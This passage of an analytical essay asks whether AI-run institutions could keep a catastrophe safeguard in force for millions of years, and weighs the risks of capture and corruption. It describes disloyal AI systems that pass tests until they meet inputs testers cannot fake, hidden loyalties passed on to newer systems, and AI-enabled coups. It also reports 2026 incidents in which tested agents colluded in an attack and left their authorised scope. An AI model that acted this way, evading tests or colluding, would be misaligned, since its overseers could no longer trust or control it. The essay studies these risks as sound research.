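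Twenty years later, parts of the plan were already impractical. Klein, Van Luik and Patterson report in *As Permanent as Practicable* (2016) that the quarries and equipment needed for granite blocks of the planned size no longer existed. They also looked at monuments that people had damaged. At the site of a 1961 underground nuclear test near WIPP, the marker had lost a plaque and had more than a dozen bullet holes, and cattle had shifted it by rubbing against it. Elsewhere, a construction company crushed a Mayan pyramid for its stone. These examples are all failures, so they are as selective as the earlier list of successes.

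Their one success is the tsunami warning stones that people put up along the coast of Japan several centuries ago. Weather has worn away many of the inscriptions, but schools in the village of Aneyoshi kept teaching the message, and the village's residents survived the tsunami of 2011. They have since put up a new stone. Klein and colleagues propose planning for 1,000 years and leaving each later society to decide whether to renew the warning.

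Burying radioactive waste in salt achieves a lasting outcome without a lasting institution, because the waste stays where people put it and slowly decays. The same approach would not work for the knowledge of how to make a pathogen, which spreads and does not decay.

### Why governments have fallen

*AGI and Lock-in* lists four causes of instability in past governments, as part of an argument that AI could remove them:

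- **Foreign intervention.** Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years before other countries defeated it. Influence from abroad can also work without an invasion. Japan almost entirely suppressed the use of guns while it was isolated, but rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853.
- **Ageing and succession.** A new leader may not share the aims of the old one. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. An analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests a smaller effect, since without ageing the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer.
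- **Technological and social change.** New methods can favour new values. Farming brought people together in large groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism to spread.
- **Rebellion.** The army or security forces may turn on a government or stand aside, or rebels may be strong enough to win against its loyal supporters.

Japan's restriction of guns is the closest parallel to a prohibition on a dangerous technology. It worked while no rival was near, and Japan abandoned it in response to an outsider that had never accepted it. This suggests that a ban confined to some countries lasts only while those countries are isolated.

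The list covers the fall of governments, but a safeguard can lapse while the government that made it remains. For example, New START ended in 2026 because its term ran out and the United States and Russia did not agree on what should follow.

### From lifespans to lapse rates

We can compare these records with what the argument needs by converting them into lapse rates per century. I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009) quotes yearly replacement risks from the constitution study, which peak at about 27 in 1,000 at age fifteen and fall to about 20 in 1,000 at fifty. These rates look slightly low, because even at the peak rate of 2.7% a year, half of all constitutions would last at least 25 years, not nineteen.

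The table compares the lapse rates in these records with the rates that would give an even chance of no lapse over a long period:

| Record or requirement | Lapse rate per century |
|---|---|
| New constitution, if half are gone by age 19 | 97% |
| Constitution aged 50, at 2% a year | 87% |
| US–Russian treaty limits, one lapse in 54 years | about 84% |
| Even chance of no lapse in 10,000 years | 0.7% |
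| Even chance of no lapse in a million years | 0.007% |
| Even chance of no lapse while the Earth is habitable | 1 in 14 million |

The treaty figure is based on a single lapse, which is consistent with lapse rates from about 9% to over 99% per century. The constitutional figures are firmer, but a constitution governs a whole state and any national crisis can end it. A narrow safeguard with few opponents might last longer.

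A fifty-year-old constitution would need a yearly risk of lapsing about 200 times lower than the observed one to reach a lapse rate of 1% per century. In the earlier example of a safeguard that can lapse, a lapse rate of 87% per century makes the future worth about 5 centuries if nobody restores the safeguard and about 10 if people always restore it after a century. Without a safeguard, the future is worth 4 centuries.

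### Do institutions grow more durable with age?

If institutions become less likely to end as they age, a safeguard that survives its first dangerous centuries might become nearly permanent. Elkins and colleagues saw reasons why a constitution's risk of ending might fall or rise with age. People grow attached to an old constitution and learn to defend it, but its provisions also go out of date. Eleven of the 78 articles in Germany's 1871 constitution dealt with railways and telegraphs. In the study's data, the risk generally declined with age, though there were too few constitutions older than fifty years to say how it changes after that.

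The average risk can fall even if no constitution becomes safer. Suppose half of all constitutions face a constant risk of 1% a year and the other half 5%. The average starts at 3%, but after fifty years most of the higher-risk constitutions have ended, and the average among the survivors is about 1.5%. The same effect occurs in Ord's example of an atom with an unknown half-life, and it could explain all of the observed decline.

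The decline is also slower than the Lindy effect would imply. If the risk fell in inverse proportion to age, a rate of 27 in 1,000 at age fifteen would become about 8 in 1,000 at fifty, but the observed rate is 20 in 1,000. Even if the risk did fall in inverse proportion to age from fifty onward, a constitution that had reached fifty would have a 0.5% chance of reaching 10,000 years. A thousand-year-old institution would still have a 9% chance of ending in the next century, and that risk would not fall to 1% until the institution was about 9,900 years old.

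## Could AI systems keep a safeguard in force for millions of years?

All the institutions in the historical record depended on people, who die, disobey and change their minds. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an institution staffed by machines could escape these weaknesses. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They think people could use AGI to record almost any goal in full detail and build an institution that pursued it faithfully. If most of the world's economic and military power backed that institution, they argue, it could last for millions of years and perhaps trillions. One of their example goals is a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction.

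If AI systems could keep a safeguard in force for millions of years, that would be a case of lock-in, a change after which some important feature of the long-term future is very unlikely to alter. The safeguard's lapse rate would also be far below any in the record of constitutions and treaties.

### Storing a goal as a mind

A written law preserves only words, so later readers have to guess what its drafters would have wanted in cases they never considered. Nobody can ask the writers of the Bible about a dilemma created by a new technology. Finnveden and his co-authors think people could store a mind as well as a text. The mind might be an emulation (a working digital copy of a human brain) or a newly designed AI system that had questioned the institution's founders at length about difficult cases. When a case was unclear, the institution would start up the stored mind, explain the facts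 and ask for a judgement.

This would partly answer the objection that fixed rules go out of date. American controls on dangerous microbes still concentrate on physical samples, but a stored judge who understood that the purpose was to stop people from making pathogens could apply the same rule to a DNA sequence sent by email. The rule would stay fixed while its applications changed, as they do under a lasting function. However, the judge would serve the founders' purpose just as faithfully if it turned out to be mistaken.

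### Copying without errors

A stored mind is a computer file, and files can decay. Under the online version of *AGI and Lock-in*, a reader asked how much extra storage it would take to keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) free of errors for a billion years. Finnveden replied with a calculation. He took an error rate reported for ordinary computer memory, about 1.5 in 100 billion per bit per day. Suppose that the computer stores each bit several times and once a day resets all the copies to the value that most of them hold. An error then becomes permanent only if most of the copies change on the same day. His assumptions give these results:

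| Copies of each bit | Chance of losing a given bit in a billion years | Expected errors in a petabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | nearly every bit |
| 3 | 1 in 4 billion | about 2 million |
| 5 | 1 in 80 billion billion | 0.0001 |

The chance of error falls exponentially with the number of copies, because with each extra pair, one more copy must fail on the same day to cause an error. Here, going from three copies to five makes the loss of a bit about 20 billion times less likely. Other codes need less storage than plain repetition. The noisy-channel theorem, a result in information theory, implies that a long enough message can reach any desired reliability with only a modest, fixed proportion of extra storage. Computation can be protected in a similar way by having several machines perform each step and using the most common answer as the input to the next.

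Repetition inside one computer does not help if an earthquake destroys the computer, so Finnveden adds copies at five separate sites. He assumes that each site loses its copy about once in three years (a 0.1% chance per day) and that somebody replaces it within a day. Under these assumptions, there is a 99.96% chance that at least one copy exists at all times for a billion years. The whole scheme takes 25 times the original storage. When the same reader asked whether this burden would weaken a civilisation that had to compete with others, Finnveden answered that only a few crucial files would need it, such as the minds of the main decision-makers.

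Together, the two kinds of failure have about a 0.05% chance of destroying the file in a billion years, or roughly 1 in 20 billion per century. For an even chance of no lapse while the Earth is habitable, the risk per century can be as high as 1 in 14 million. But the result depends on quick repair. If replacing a lost copy took a month instead of a day, by the same arithmetic all five sites would fail together after a few million years on average. Somebody also has to supply electricity and new hardware throughout. Storage is therefore unlikely to be the weakest part of the plan if the rest of the institution keeps working.

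### Keeping the goal steady while the system learns

Error correction keeps a program running as written, but it cannot prevent changes that result from the program running correctly. An AI system that enforced a weapons ban would have to learn new chemistry and follow new political disputes. This learning might shift its goals if they were mixed up with its other knowledge, as human values seem to be. Finnveden and his co-authors admit that they cannot identify and exclude every possible source of such drift.

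Their main remedy is to give the most authority to the systems that have changed least. The institution could frequently reset most systems to a tested state. It could also start a fresh copy of the original judge for each important decision and tell it only what it needs to know. Some jobs, such as engineering, need long experience. An AI engineer might work on a design for months while copies of it with much less time on the subject approved or rejected each proposal.

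The institution would also test its systems in simulated emergencies and inspect their internal computations for signs of disloyalty. A disloyal system could still behave well until it received an input that its testers were unable to fake, such as the factors of a very large number that nobody knew how to factorise. The proposed answer is to supervise a system whenever it receives an input of a kind that the testers could not have produced.

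The institution could deal with random drift by asking many copies and following the majority. Suppose that each copy has a 1% chance of misjudging a new case and that the copies err independently. Three copies reach a wrong majority if exactly two of them err or all three do:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298

That is about 1 in 3,400, and more copies improve it quickly. Now suppose that a tenth of each copy's errors come from a flaw that all the copies share, so that in one case in a thousand they are all wrong together. Each copy is still wrong 1% of the time, but the majority does much worse:

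| Copies voting | All errors independent | A tenth of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 805 |
| 5 | 1 in 102,000 | 1 in 993 |
| 9 | 1 in 82 million | 1 in 1,000 |

If the voters share a flaw that makes them all wrong in 1 of every 1,000 cases, adding voters can't push the error rate below that, just as adding space settlements can't push the risk below that of a disaster that would hit them all. If the voters had one case to decide each century for a million years, and a single wrong answer ended the safeguard, nine independent voters would have about a 99.99% chance of keeping it in force. With the shared flaw, the chance would be 0.0045%.

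Copies of one AI system are likely to share errors, because identical minds with identical information make identical mistakes. *AGI and Lock-in* therefore recommends using votes among the copies only to guard against drift that is effectively random. It also proposes giving the copies different summaries of a case, with the arguments in different orders, and treating disagreement as a warning. This would expose flaws that depend on how the evidence is presented, but would miss a flaw that misleads every copy however the evidence is presented.

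One reader illustrated this objection with a civilisation that has locked in the aim of maximising pleasure. An AI system finds a seemingly excellent argument for a new and more efficient way to produce it. The argument is flawed, but all the civilisation's AI systems share a weakness in reasoning that leads them to accept it, and they end up producing something else. A safeguard could fail in the same way if a clever argument persuaded every judge that a dangerous experiment was outside the ban. The reader could not see how to design a filter that would catch all such arguments. Finnveden replied that careful civilisations could redo their reasoning under many different conditions. An institution could also limit most of its systems to narrow jobs and allow none to do anything resembling philosophy, though he thought this was a bad idea.

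An institution that feared drift most could go further and stop technological progress and social change, so that no new cases arose. The reader thought the losses from lock-in mattered more than its feasibility, since a method that sacrificed 99% of the future's value would be of little use. These losses are especially awkward for a safeguard, because Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe.

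### An institution without rivals

Even a perfectly loyal institution could lose a war or be destroyed by a natural disaster. Finnveden and his co-authors think natural disasters would pose little threat. Large asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions endanger the whole world mainly by blocking sunlight for several years, which kills plants and the animals that eat them. AI systems don't need crops and could run on nuclear power or stored energy. Biological diseases don't infect computers. In the long run, the institution would have to leave the Earth before the ageing Sun made it uninhabitable.

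This argument addresses only whether the institution survives, but a safeguard is also meant to protect humanity. A volcanic winter might kill every human and leave the machines running. The lapse rate would then be zero, but the residual risk of extinction could still be high.

The argument that human rivals could be held off assumes a "dominant institution" with uncontested military and economic power, as many loyal AI systems as it needs, and the aim of staying in control. Those systems would do all its essential work, including generating energy and commanding the armed forces, so a strike or a mutiny could do it no serious harm. Opponents would have to take active steps against it, and the institution could watch for those steps because its AI systems would far outnumber the people.

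Surveillance would be expensive at first. In 2022, chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent, so having one AI watch one person all year would have cost about $88,000. If computing prices kept falling at the slowest historical rate that the researchers cite, this would drop to about $2,400 after twenty years. They doubt that the institution would need so much surveillance, since it might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength, or leaving for parts of space that it did not govern.

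Such a system need not leave people politically powerless, since it could prevent revolutions and still let them change its rules by voting. *AGI and Lock-in* names cybersecurity as the main uncertainty, because a hack that would do only local damage in a decentralised world might spread everywhere if power were centralised. Someone might also seize control of the whole system without causing it to collapse.

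### How sure are its proponents?

Finnveden and his co-authors think the arguments about storage and about defending a dominant institution are solid, and the argument about keeping AI systems faithful is somewhat less certain. They are "especially confident" that a civilisation could be stable for millions of years on Earth, because such stability is compatible with complete stagnation. Lasting a trillion years would require space travel and might bring encounters with alien civilisations. Leaving aliens aside, they think it is more likely than not that a society could last that long. They say their arguments support a probability of at least 20%.

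These figures concern whether such an institution is feasible, not whether anyone will build one. The researchers also do not claim that it would be possible as soon as AGI arrived, or that it would be good. Perhaps almost nobody would choose to create an institution whose goal they could not later change. Stability might also take little effort if technology stopped advancing, people stopped dying of old age, and anyone could easily give AI systems lasting goals.

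The researchers are most confident about permanent safeguards in the least attractive case, a civilisation that has stopped changing. Such a civilisation can keep its rules easily, and it also faces fewer new dangers. One that kept inventing things would need a safeguard that can learn, and they are least sure about safeguards of that kind.

### Do present choices wash out?

Muñoz Morán doubts that efforts to reduce risk have effects lasting more than about fifty years. A broader version of this doubt is that the effects of nearly everything people do now, except preventing extinction, will eventually "wash out". MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) responds to both claims.

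MacAskill first argues that extinction is less of an exception than it seems. He thinks that if humans died out, there is a more than 50% chance that another species would replace them on Earth, and about a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of space if no species did. On those figures, preventing extinction changes whether there is any civilisation here only about a quarter of the time, and otherwise changes which civilisation there is. An AI takeover would also leave a civilisation behind, run by machines. Anyone who thinks it important to prevent a takeover already believes that events this century can have a predictable, lasting effect on how good the future is.

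Few past choices have had lasting effects. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, whose ball moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. He thinks much of this unpredictability came from limits that technology may remove. Rulers die, they cannot choose the next generation's values, and their institutions stop representing them. Future leaders might live indefinitely or rely on AI systems that enforce a constitution. They might also design the preferences of the new beings, mostly AI, who will make up the population. People might alter their own minds so that no evidence could change a chosen belief. Fewer outside shocks would upset these leaders' plans if technological progress had ended, if one power dominated the world, or if defence had become so much easier than attack that nobody could conquer anyone else.

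Two countries could protect a safeguard by signing a treaty that all military and police AI on both sides must obey, and inspecting each other's systems to confirm that they will. Russia suspended New START by a political decision in 2023. A government would find that much harder if its armed forces refused to break the treaty. The inspections would require a far better understanding of how AI systems work inside than anyone has today.

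Permanence could come in stages. MacAskill describes a government that can secure its power for only ten years, but uses that time to secure the next twenty, then the next forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He gives no failure rates, but the result depends on them. If the government has a 10% chance of losing power in each stage, it has about a 17% chance of completing the seventeen stages that reach 1.3 million years, and no chance of lasting for ever. If the chance of failure instead starts at 10% and halves at each stage, the government has about an 81% chance of lasting for ever. It has a chance of lasting for ever only if the later stages become safer fast enough.

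MacAskill personally estimates that this century will reduce the variance in the future's value (how widely the possible outcomes differ) by about a third, mostly through events other than human extinction or AI takeover. The mechanisms involved do not favour any particular outcome. To illustrate immortality, he imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

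### Competition and decay

Holden Karnofsky, who argued in a series of essays that this may be the most important century in history, also listed weak points in that argument. In *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, he agrees that technology could remove several causes of change, including ageing, generational turnover and natural disasters. But a government with complete control at home can still face attack from abroad, and he sees no particular reason to expect new technology to end this competition between societies.

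Karnofsky suggests three ways competition might stop. The first country to develop advanced AI could gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead within months, the great powers might agree to divide up space, or settlements in space might be much easier to defend than to attack. If none of these happened, competition could still make the future predictable by filling it with the most aggressive and hard-working beings. Karnofsky also thinks that societies open to change have many chances to become closed, whereas a few years under a society that wants lock-in might settle matters indefinitely. He adds that he is "far from confident" in his thinking.

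The economist Robin Hanson is much more sceptical. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, responds to MacAskill's argument in an earlier book that values could be locked in. Hanson argues that immortality guarantees neither stable values nor control of the world. Firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, but their values often change greatly. Bacteria, which biologists until recently thought immortal, have always competed. He adds that even a power that ruled the Earth for a very long time would meet alien rivals in about a billion years. MacAskill wants central authorities to give humanity time to reflect before it fixes any values, but Hanson fears that these authorities could themselves cause lock-in.

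Karnofsky had imagined virtual worlds that reset themselves whenever some key feature changed. In the comments on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that lock-in needs either a government for the whole civilisation or a very strong local advantage for defenders, and that digital life adds nothing to either. Karnofsky agreed that those conditions matter, but argued that once they held, digital tools would make it far easier to turn momentary power into lasting control. A society could reset its minds but keep the results of its research, and so lose less ground to competitors. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi similarly writes that a world government or a strong defensive advantage could stop competitive pressure, as could strong coordination among many states, and finds it hard to see what else could.

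Hanson seems right on this point. The digital methods protect a safeguard against its own mistakes, but its protection against rivals depends entirely on the assumption of dominance. In a world of competing states, a safeguard run by AI would face the same pressures that ended the treaties of the past fifty years, unless the states had given up the power to withdraw.

Hanson's other objection is that large organisations decay from within. In *Will World Government Rot?* on Overcoming Bias, he observes that each change to a big software system tends to make its parts more dependent on one another. Further changes become harder, and eventually engineers discard the system and start again. Legal codes grow tangled similarly, although rulers occasionally simplify them, as the emperor Justinian did with Roman law. Firms' death rate does not seem to depend on their age, but older firms grow more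 slowly. He also cites a 2023 survival analysis as showing that premodern states decayed with time, the opposite of what the Lindy effect would predict. Hanson presents rot as a risk for world government, not a certainty.

Resetting a system restores it exactly, but it removes everything the system has learned along with the decay. Overcoming Bias' *More Than Death, Fear Decay* distinguishes simple systems, which people can renew by replacing worn parts, from complex ones that adapt to their surroundings. Complex systems decay because they adapt, and the resulting changes rarely come in parts that someone could replace. The institution could keep its knowledge in records outside the minds it resets. Over a million years, though, those records would grow into a vast body of precedents and procedures, and each newly reset judge would have to rely on someone's summary of them.

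### Would the AI systems obey?

All of these methods require AI systems that share the institution's goals from the start. Voting doesn't help if the copies are disloyal, and resetting a system that began disloyal makes it disloyal again. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares as arguing that knowing how a mind was trained tells us little about what it will want in other circumstances. AI systems that maintained a safeguard for a million years would spend nearly all of that time in circumstances unlike those they were trained in.

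Finnveden and his co-authors think a dominant institution would face an easier version of the problem than today's developers do. It would need only systems as capable as humans, which are easier to check than much more capable ones. Because it could forbid rival systems, it could use slow and expensive methods, such as studying one system's workings in great detail before relying on it. Its systems could enforce a weapons ban without sharing its values exactly, as long as they stopped every flagrant violation and rarely interfered with anything else. AI enforcement is therefore more plausible for a narrow safeguard than for a complete set of moral values.

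By October 2026, nobody had shown that developers could solve even the easier version. In July, agents that the AI company OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. More than half of the agents went wrong together, so a majority vote among AI systems might not catch errors. In September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI shelved the public release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. These incidents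 are strong evidence against entrusting a safeguard to present AI systems. They are weaker evidence that nobody could ever build a trustworthy one, because competing companies built these systems quickly, whereas the claim in *AGI and Lock-in* concerns patient builders with no rivals.

The easier version is also available only after an institution has become dominant. To reach that point, its founders would have to rely on AI systems they had developed under competition, or on an agreement among governments to stop competing.

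## How could a permanent safeguard itself cause a catastrophe?

The founders of an AI-run safeguard would need uncontested power before they could make it last for millions of years, and anyone with that much power could also ruin humanity's prospects. The safeguard could be captured, meaning that someone seizes it and uses it to rule. It could become corrupted, so that its offices and rules survive after it has stopped preventing anything. It could also fail through brittleness, by working exactly as designed in a situation its designers had not foreseen, and so doing harm or blocking a remedy. Ord counts a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe, so a safeguard could cause an existential catastrophe without killing anyone.

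### Capture

A body strong enough to stop every dangerous experiment would have the powers that a dictator wants. In *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter of the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether a worldwide dictatorship could become permanent. He notes that the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century killed more than 100 million civilians, although they needed only a small fraction of that brutality to stay in power and used the rest to turn ordinary people into willing servants.

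Those governments did not last long, and Caplan asked whether this was inherent or a matter of luck. In extracts from his draft on the economics website Econlib (2005), he attributes it to a dilemma. A regime survives for generations only if each new set of leaders believes in it. But as long as freer countries exist, the regime has to let its future leaders deal with them or fall dangerously behind, and this contact weakens their belief. A world government would have no rivals to keep up with, so Caplan calls movement towards one the great political danger.

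He thinks the main technological danger is anything that solves the problem of succession. In a passage from the chapter that he reprinted in *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom*, he suggests that a moderate regime might use genetic tests to keep people inclined to critical thinking out of the ruling party, and a more ambitious one might breed loyal citizens. AI systems that never age would solve the succession problem more directly.

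The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people harmed by a world government's policies could not escape them by moving elsewhere. An Econlib reader similarly argued that governments already ignore written limits on their power and would do so more readily if their subjects had nowhere to go. Another reader replied that a democratic world federation might be safer than it sounds, because a would-be despot could no longer use a foreign enemy to justify extraordinary powers. But under a global safeguard, a despot could instead cite the danger it guards against.

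Capture on this scale may still be unlikely because, according to *Stable totalitarianism*, an online overview of the problem, it would take several unlikely steps. A regime would first have to dominate a large part of the world, by conquest or by taking over a great power or a world government, and then entrench itself. If each step had a one in ten chance of succeeding, the chance of both would be 1%. But if a safeguard already had its own worldwide police, whoever seized it would have the dominance and would only need to entrench themselves.

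Bostrom recognises this problem in his own proposal for global policing. He writes that building a surveillance system and keeping it on standby risks "turnkey totalitarianism", even if its builders never intend to use it. He replies that a system built carefully in a calm period might forestall a worse one built in a panic, and that its designers could require several independent parties to give permission before anyone used it.

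Suppose three independent bodies must all agree, and each has a 10% chance per century of being captured by the wrong people. The chance that all three are captured is 0.1%. But if each also has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing consent in an emergency, there is a 14% chance that at least one will refuse. Adding more bodies makes capture less likely and paralysis more likely. One ideology or briber could also win over all three, in which case they would not be independent.

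If AI systems enforce a permanent safeguard, someone who seizes control of it needs fewer accomplices. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that anyone who seizes a country today depends on many soldiers and officials, who may refuse to cooperate, and that AI systems able to replace them would remove this check. The paper identifies three sources of danger: AI systems loyal to a leader rather than the law, loyalties that a developer has hidden in a system, and a small group's exclusive access to the most capable AI. AI systems might also pass hidden loyalties on to newer systems they help build.

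An AI-run safeguard could present all three dangers at once, because its permanence would come from loyalty and exclusive power. The proposed remedies are AI systems that refuse to assist a coup no matter who orders it, outside audits for hidden loyalties, and access for several parties. Similarly, *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) recommends distributing power within the institutions that will govern AGI, so that no single country or company predominates.

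In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) use the term response risk for the danger created by measures against another danger. They think fear of extinction would be an ideal excuse for what they call the "Stomp Reflex", in which governments use emergency powers to reassert their authority. Forty-five days after the attacks of September 2001, the United States adopted the Patriot Act, which widened the state's powers of detention and surveillance. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which countries whose executives used more emergency provisions had more deaths, after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster. That could be because emergency powers do harm, or because badly prepared governments rely on them more.

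Their best example is nuclear weapons. The threat of sudden attack led the United States to give the president sole power to launch them, an arrangement the writer Elaine Scarry calls "thermonuclear monarchy". The threat also justified a great expansion of military secrecy. These powers have outlasted the Cold War, which supports the worry about permanent emergencies. However, no president has used them to abolish elections, so the case shows a lasting concentration of power rather than a complete capture.

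Cremer and Kemp want deliberative assemblies of ordinary citizens to approve or reject proposals for reducing existential risk. They argue that democracies prevent famines and fight fewer wars, and that surveys show little public support for using nuclear weapons. They also doubt that extreme powers are necessary, since the 1976 convention against hostile weather modification seems to have curtailed research without a global police force. That is a weak test of their claim, because few armies had much to gain from changing the weather. And the evidence about democracies comes from individual countries, whose voters can compare their government with others.

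A safeguard might serve the wrong ends even without a coup. Hobson and Corry discuss Nathan Sears's proposal to treat humanity's survival as a matter of security, much as governments treat national defence. They point out that naming humanity as the thing to be protected gives power to whoever speaks for it, and they fear "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". On this view, powerful countries could found a safeguard on terms that suit themselves. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is somewhat like this, because it recognises five countries as nuclear powers and forbids its other members to acquire nuclear weapons. But it has probably also slowed the spread of those weapons, so an unfair safeguard can still reduce risk.

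### How much capture would cancel the benefit?

Compounding makes a small chance of capture dangerous in the same way as a small chance of extinction. Extinction and a tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow are both absorbing states, meaning states that humanity can never leave. If humanity has a fixed chance of entering an absorbing state each century, the chance that it has entered one approaches certainty over time.

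The capture rate, *c*, is the chance per century that somebody takes over the safeguard and uses it for other ends. With a residual risk *q* while the safeguard works, the chance of avoiding both extinction and capture for *n* centuries is

[(1 − *q*)(1 − *c*)]ⁿ

Suppose that the risk *r* without a safeguard is 1% per century, that the safeguard cuts it to a *q* of 0.1%, and that *c* is 0.5%. These numbers are only illustrative. If capture is permanent and as bad as extinction, humanity has a 55% chance of avoiding both for 10,000 years. Without the safeguard, it has a 37% chance of avoiding extinction. The safeguard stops being worthwhile when *c* reaches

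(*r* − *q*)/(1 − *q*)

which is about 0.9%. A safeguard that removes nine-tenths of the risk of extinction would therefore do more harm than good if somebody captured it more than about once in 11,000 years on average.

Caplan's estimates give some idea of what *c* might be. On Econlib (2008), he quotes his unconditional probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand, which is 5%. Spread evenly, that is about 0.5% per century. The chapter also gives two conditional estimates. If the number of independent countries does not fall, his probability drops to 0.1%, and if it falls to one, his probability rises to 25%. Using these as capture rates gives the following results:

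| Situation | Capture rate per century | Chance of avoiding extinction and capture for 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard, number of countries does not fall | 0.01% | 90% |
| Safeguard, Caplan's overall estimate | 0.5% | 55% |
| Safeguard at the break-even rate | 0.9% | 37% |
| Safeguard, one world government | 2.8% | 5% |
| No safeguard, *r* of 1% | none | 37% |

Caplan admits his figures are guesses, and they cover tyrannies that arise for any reason and might eventually end. But the gap between his two conditional estimates matters more than either estimate. At a capture rate of 2.8%, even a safeguard that removed every other danger would do more harm than good if *r* were 1%. If governments could run the safeguard together while remaining independent, it could leave *q* at almost 1% and still be worth having. A weaker safeguard in a world of many countries might therefore be safer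 than a nearly perfect one that needed a world government.

The result also depends heavily on *r*. If *r* is one in six, as Ord estimates, humanity would have only a 16% chance of surviving a thousand years without protection. A safeguard that cut *r* to 0.1% but required a world government would give humanity about a 75% chance of avoiding both extinction and tyranny, even at Caplan's highest rate. If *r* is 0.2%, the break-even capture rate would be only 0.1%. Caplan wrote that nuclear war was the only danger in *Global Catastrophic Risks* that gave him pause. Much of his disagreement with Bostrom and Ord may therefore be about how dangerous the world is without a safeguard.

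Caplan also argues from history that "moderation and inaction are underrated". He says countries that did nothing about poverty in the twentieth century often grew rich, while many that waged total war on it starved. This is good evidence about problems that people can survive while they wait, but weak evidence about a catastrophe that nobody would survive.

Counting capture as equal to extinction is a simplification. If people could reverse half of all captures before lasting harm was done, the break-even rate would double to 1.8%. Someone who thought an endless tyranny worse than extinction would set it lower. The rates also have to fall if the future is very long. With *q* fixed at 0.1% and *c* at 0.5%, humanity would almost certainly suffer extinction or capture within a million years, with a five-in-six chance that it would be capture. For an even chance of avoiding both for as long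 as the Earth stays habitable, the two rates together could not exceed 1 in 14 million.

### Corruption

A safeguard can also fail without changing hands or losing its formal authority. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no end date and no provision for inspections. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

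The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention and was one of the three governments that kept its official documents. Soon after signing, it secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and medicines. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the programme, whose agents included anthrax, plague and smallpox.

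In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but little proof of the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

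The convention stayed in force throughout those years, so it would count as a survivor in a data set like the one on constitutions. It may have made the deception easier, because it allows work with dangerous microbes for peaceful and protective purposes, which gave Biopreparat a cover story. Other governments also had less reason to prepare defences against weapons that its members had promised not to make.

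Corruption can do more damage than an open lapse because nobody starts repairs until somebody notices. The earlier example had a safeguard with a 1% lapse rate and a 20% risk in each unprotected century. In that example, the future is worth about 336 centuries if people restore the safeguard after one century. If they take three centuries to discover the failure, the value falls to about 173, and if they take ten, it falls to about 104, not much more than the 95 it would be worth if nobody ever restored the safeguard.

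The absence of catastrophes doesn't reveal the problem either, because an agency that stopped doing its job centuries ago could have nearly the same record as one that never failed. At a risk of 1% per century without protection and 0.1% with it, a century passes safely 99% of the time if the safeguard has failed and 99.9% of the time if it is working. A quiet century therefore favours the hypothesis that it is working by odds of only about 1.01 to 1, and even ten thousand quiet years would favour it by only about 2.5 to 1.

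Someone therefore has to test the safeguard deliberately. In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that they had sent disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus to 38 companies that sell synthetic DNA, and that 36 had filled them. The test exposed a weakness in the companies' screening of orders before an attack revealed it.

Inspections can also expose violations sooner. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has a permanent inspectorate. Syria joined in 2013 and handed over a large stockpile, but kept using chemical weapons. International investigators had attributed chlorine attacks to its forces by 2016, and attributed a sarin attack to them in 2017. Exposing Syria's violations took three or four years, compared with seventeen for the Soviet programme, but did not end the attacks.

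Checking for biological weapons is harder because the same fermenters can make vaccines or weapons. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would fail to catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. More than fifty years after its signing, the convention still has no inspectorate.

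A safeguard can gradually lose its purpose without anyone cheating. Cremer and Kemp say that American nuclear secrecy was of doubtful use in stopping the spread of the weapons but weakened democratic control over the military. The secrecy survived partly because it had become useful to the people who kept the secrets. In Rome, Augustus kept the consuls, the Senate and the elections while he gathered power for himself. An institution that keeps its name and staff after losing its purpose can be harder to replace than one that has visibly collapsed.

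### Brittle failure

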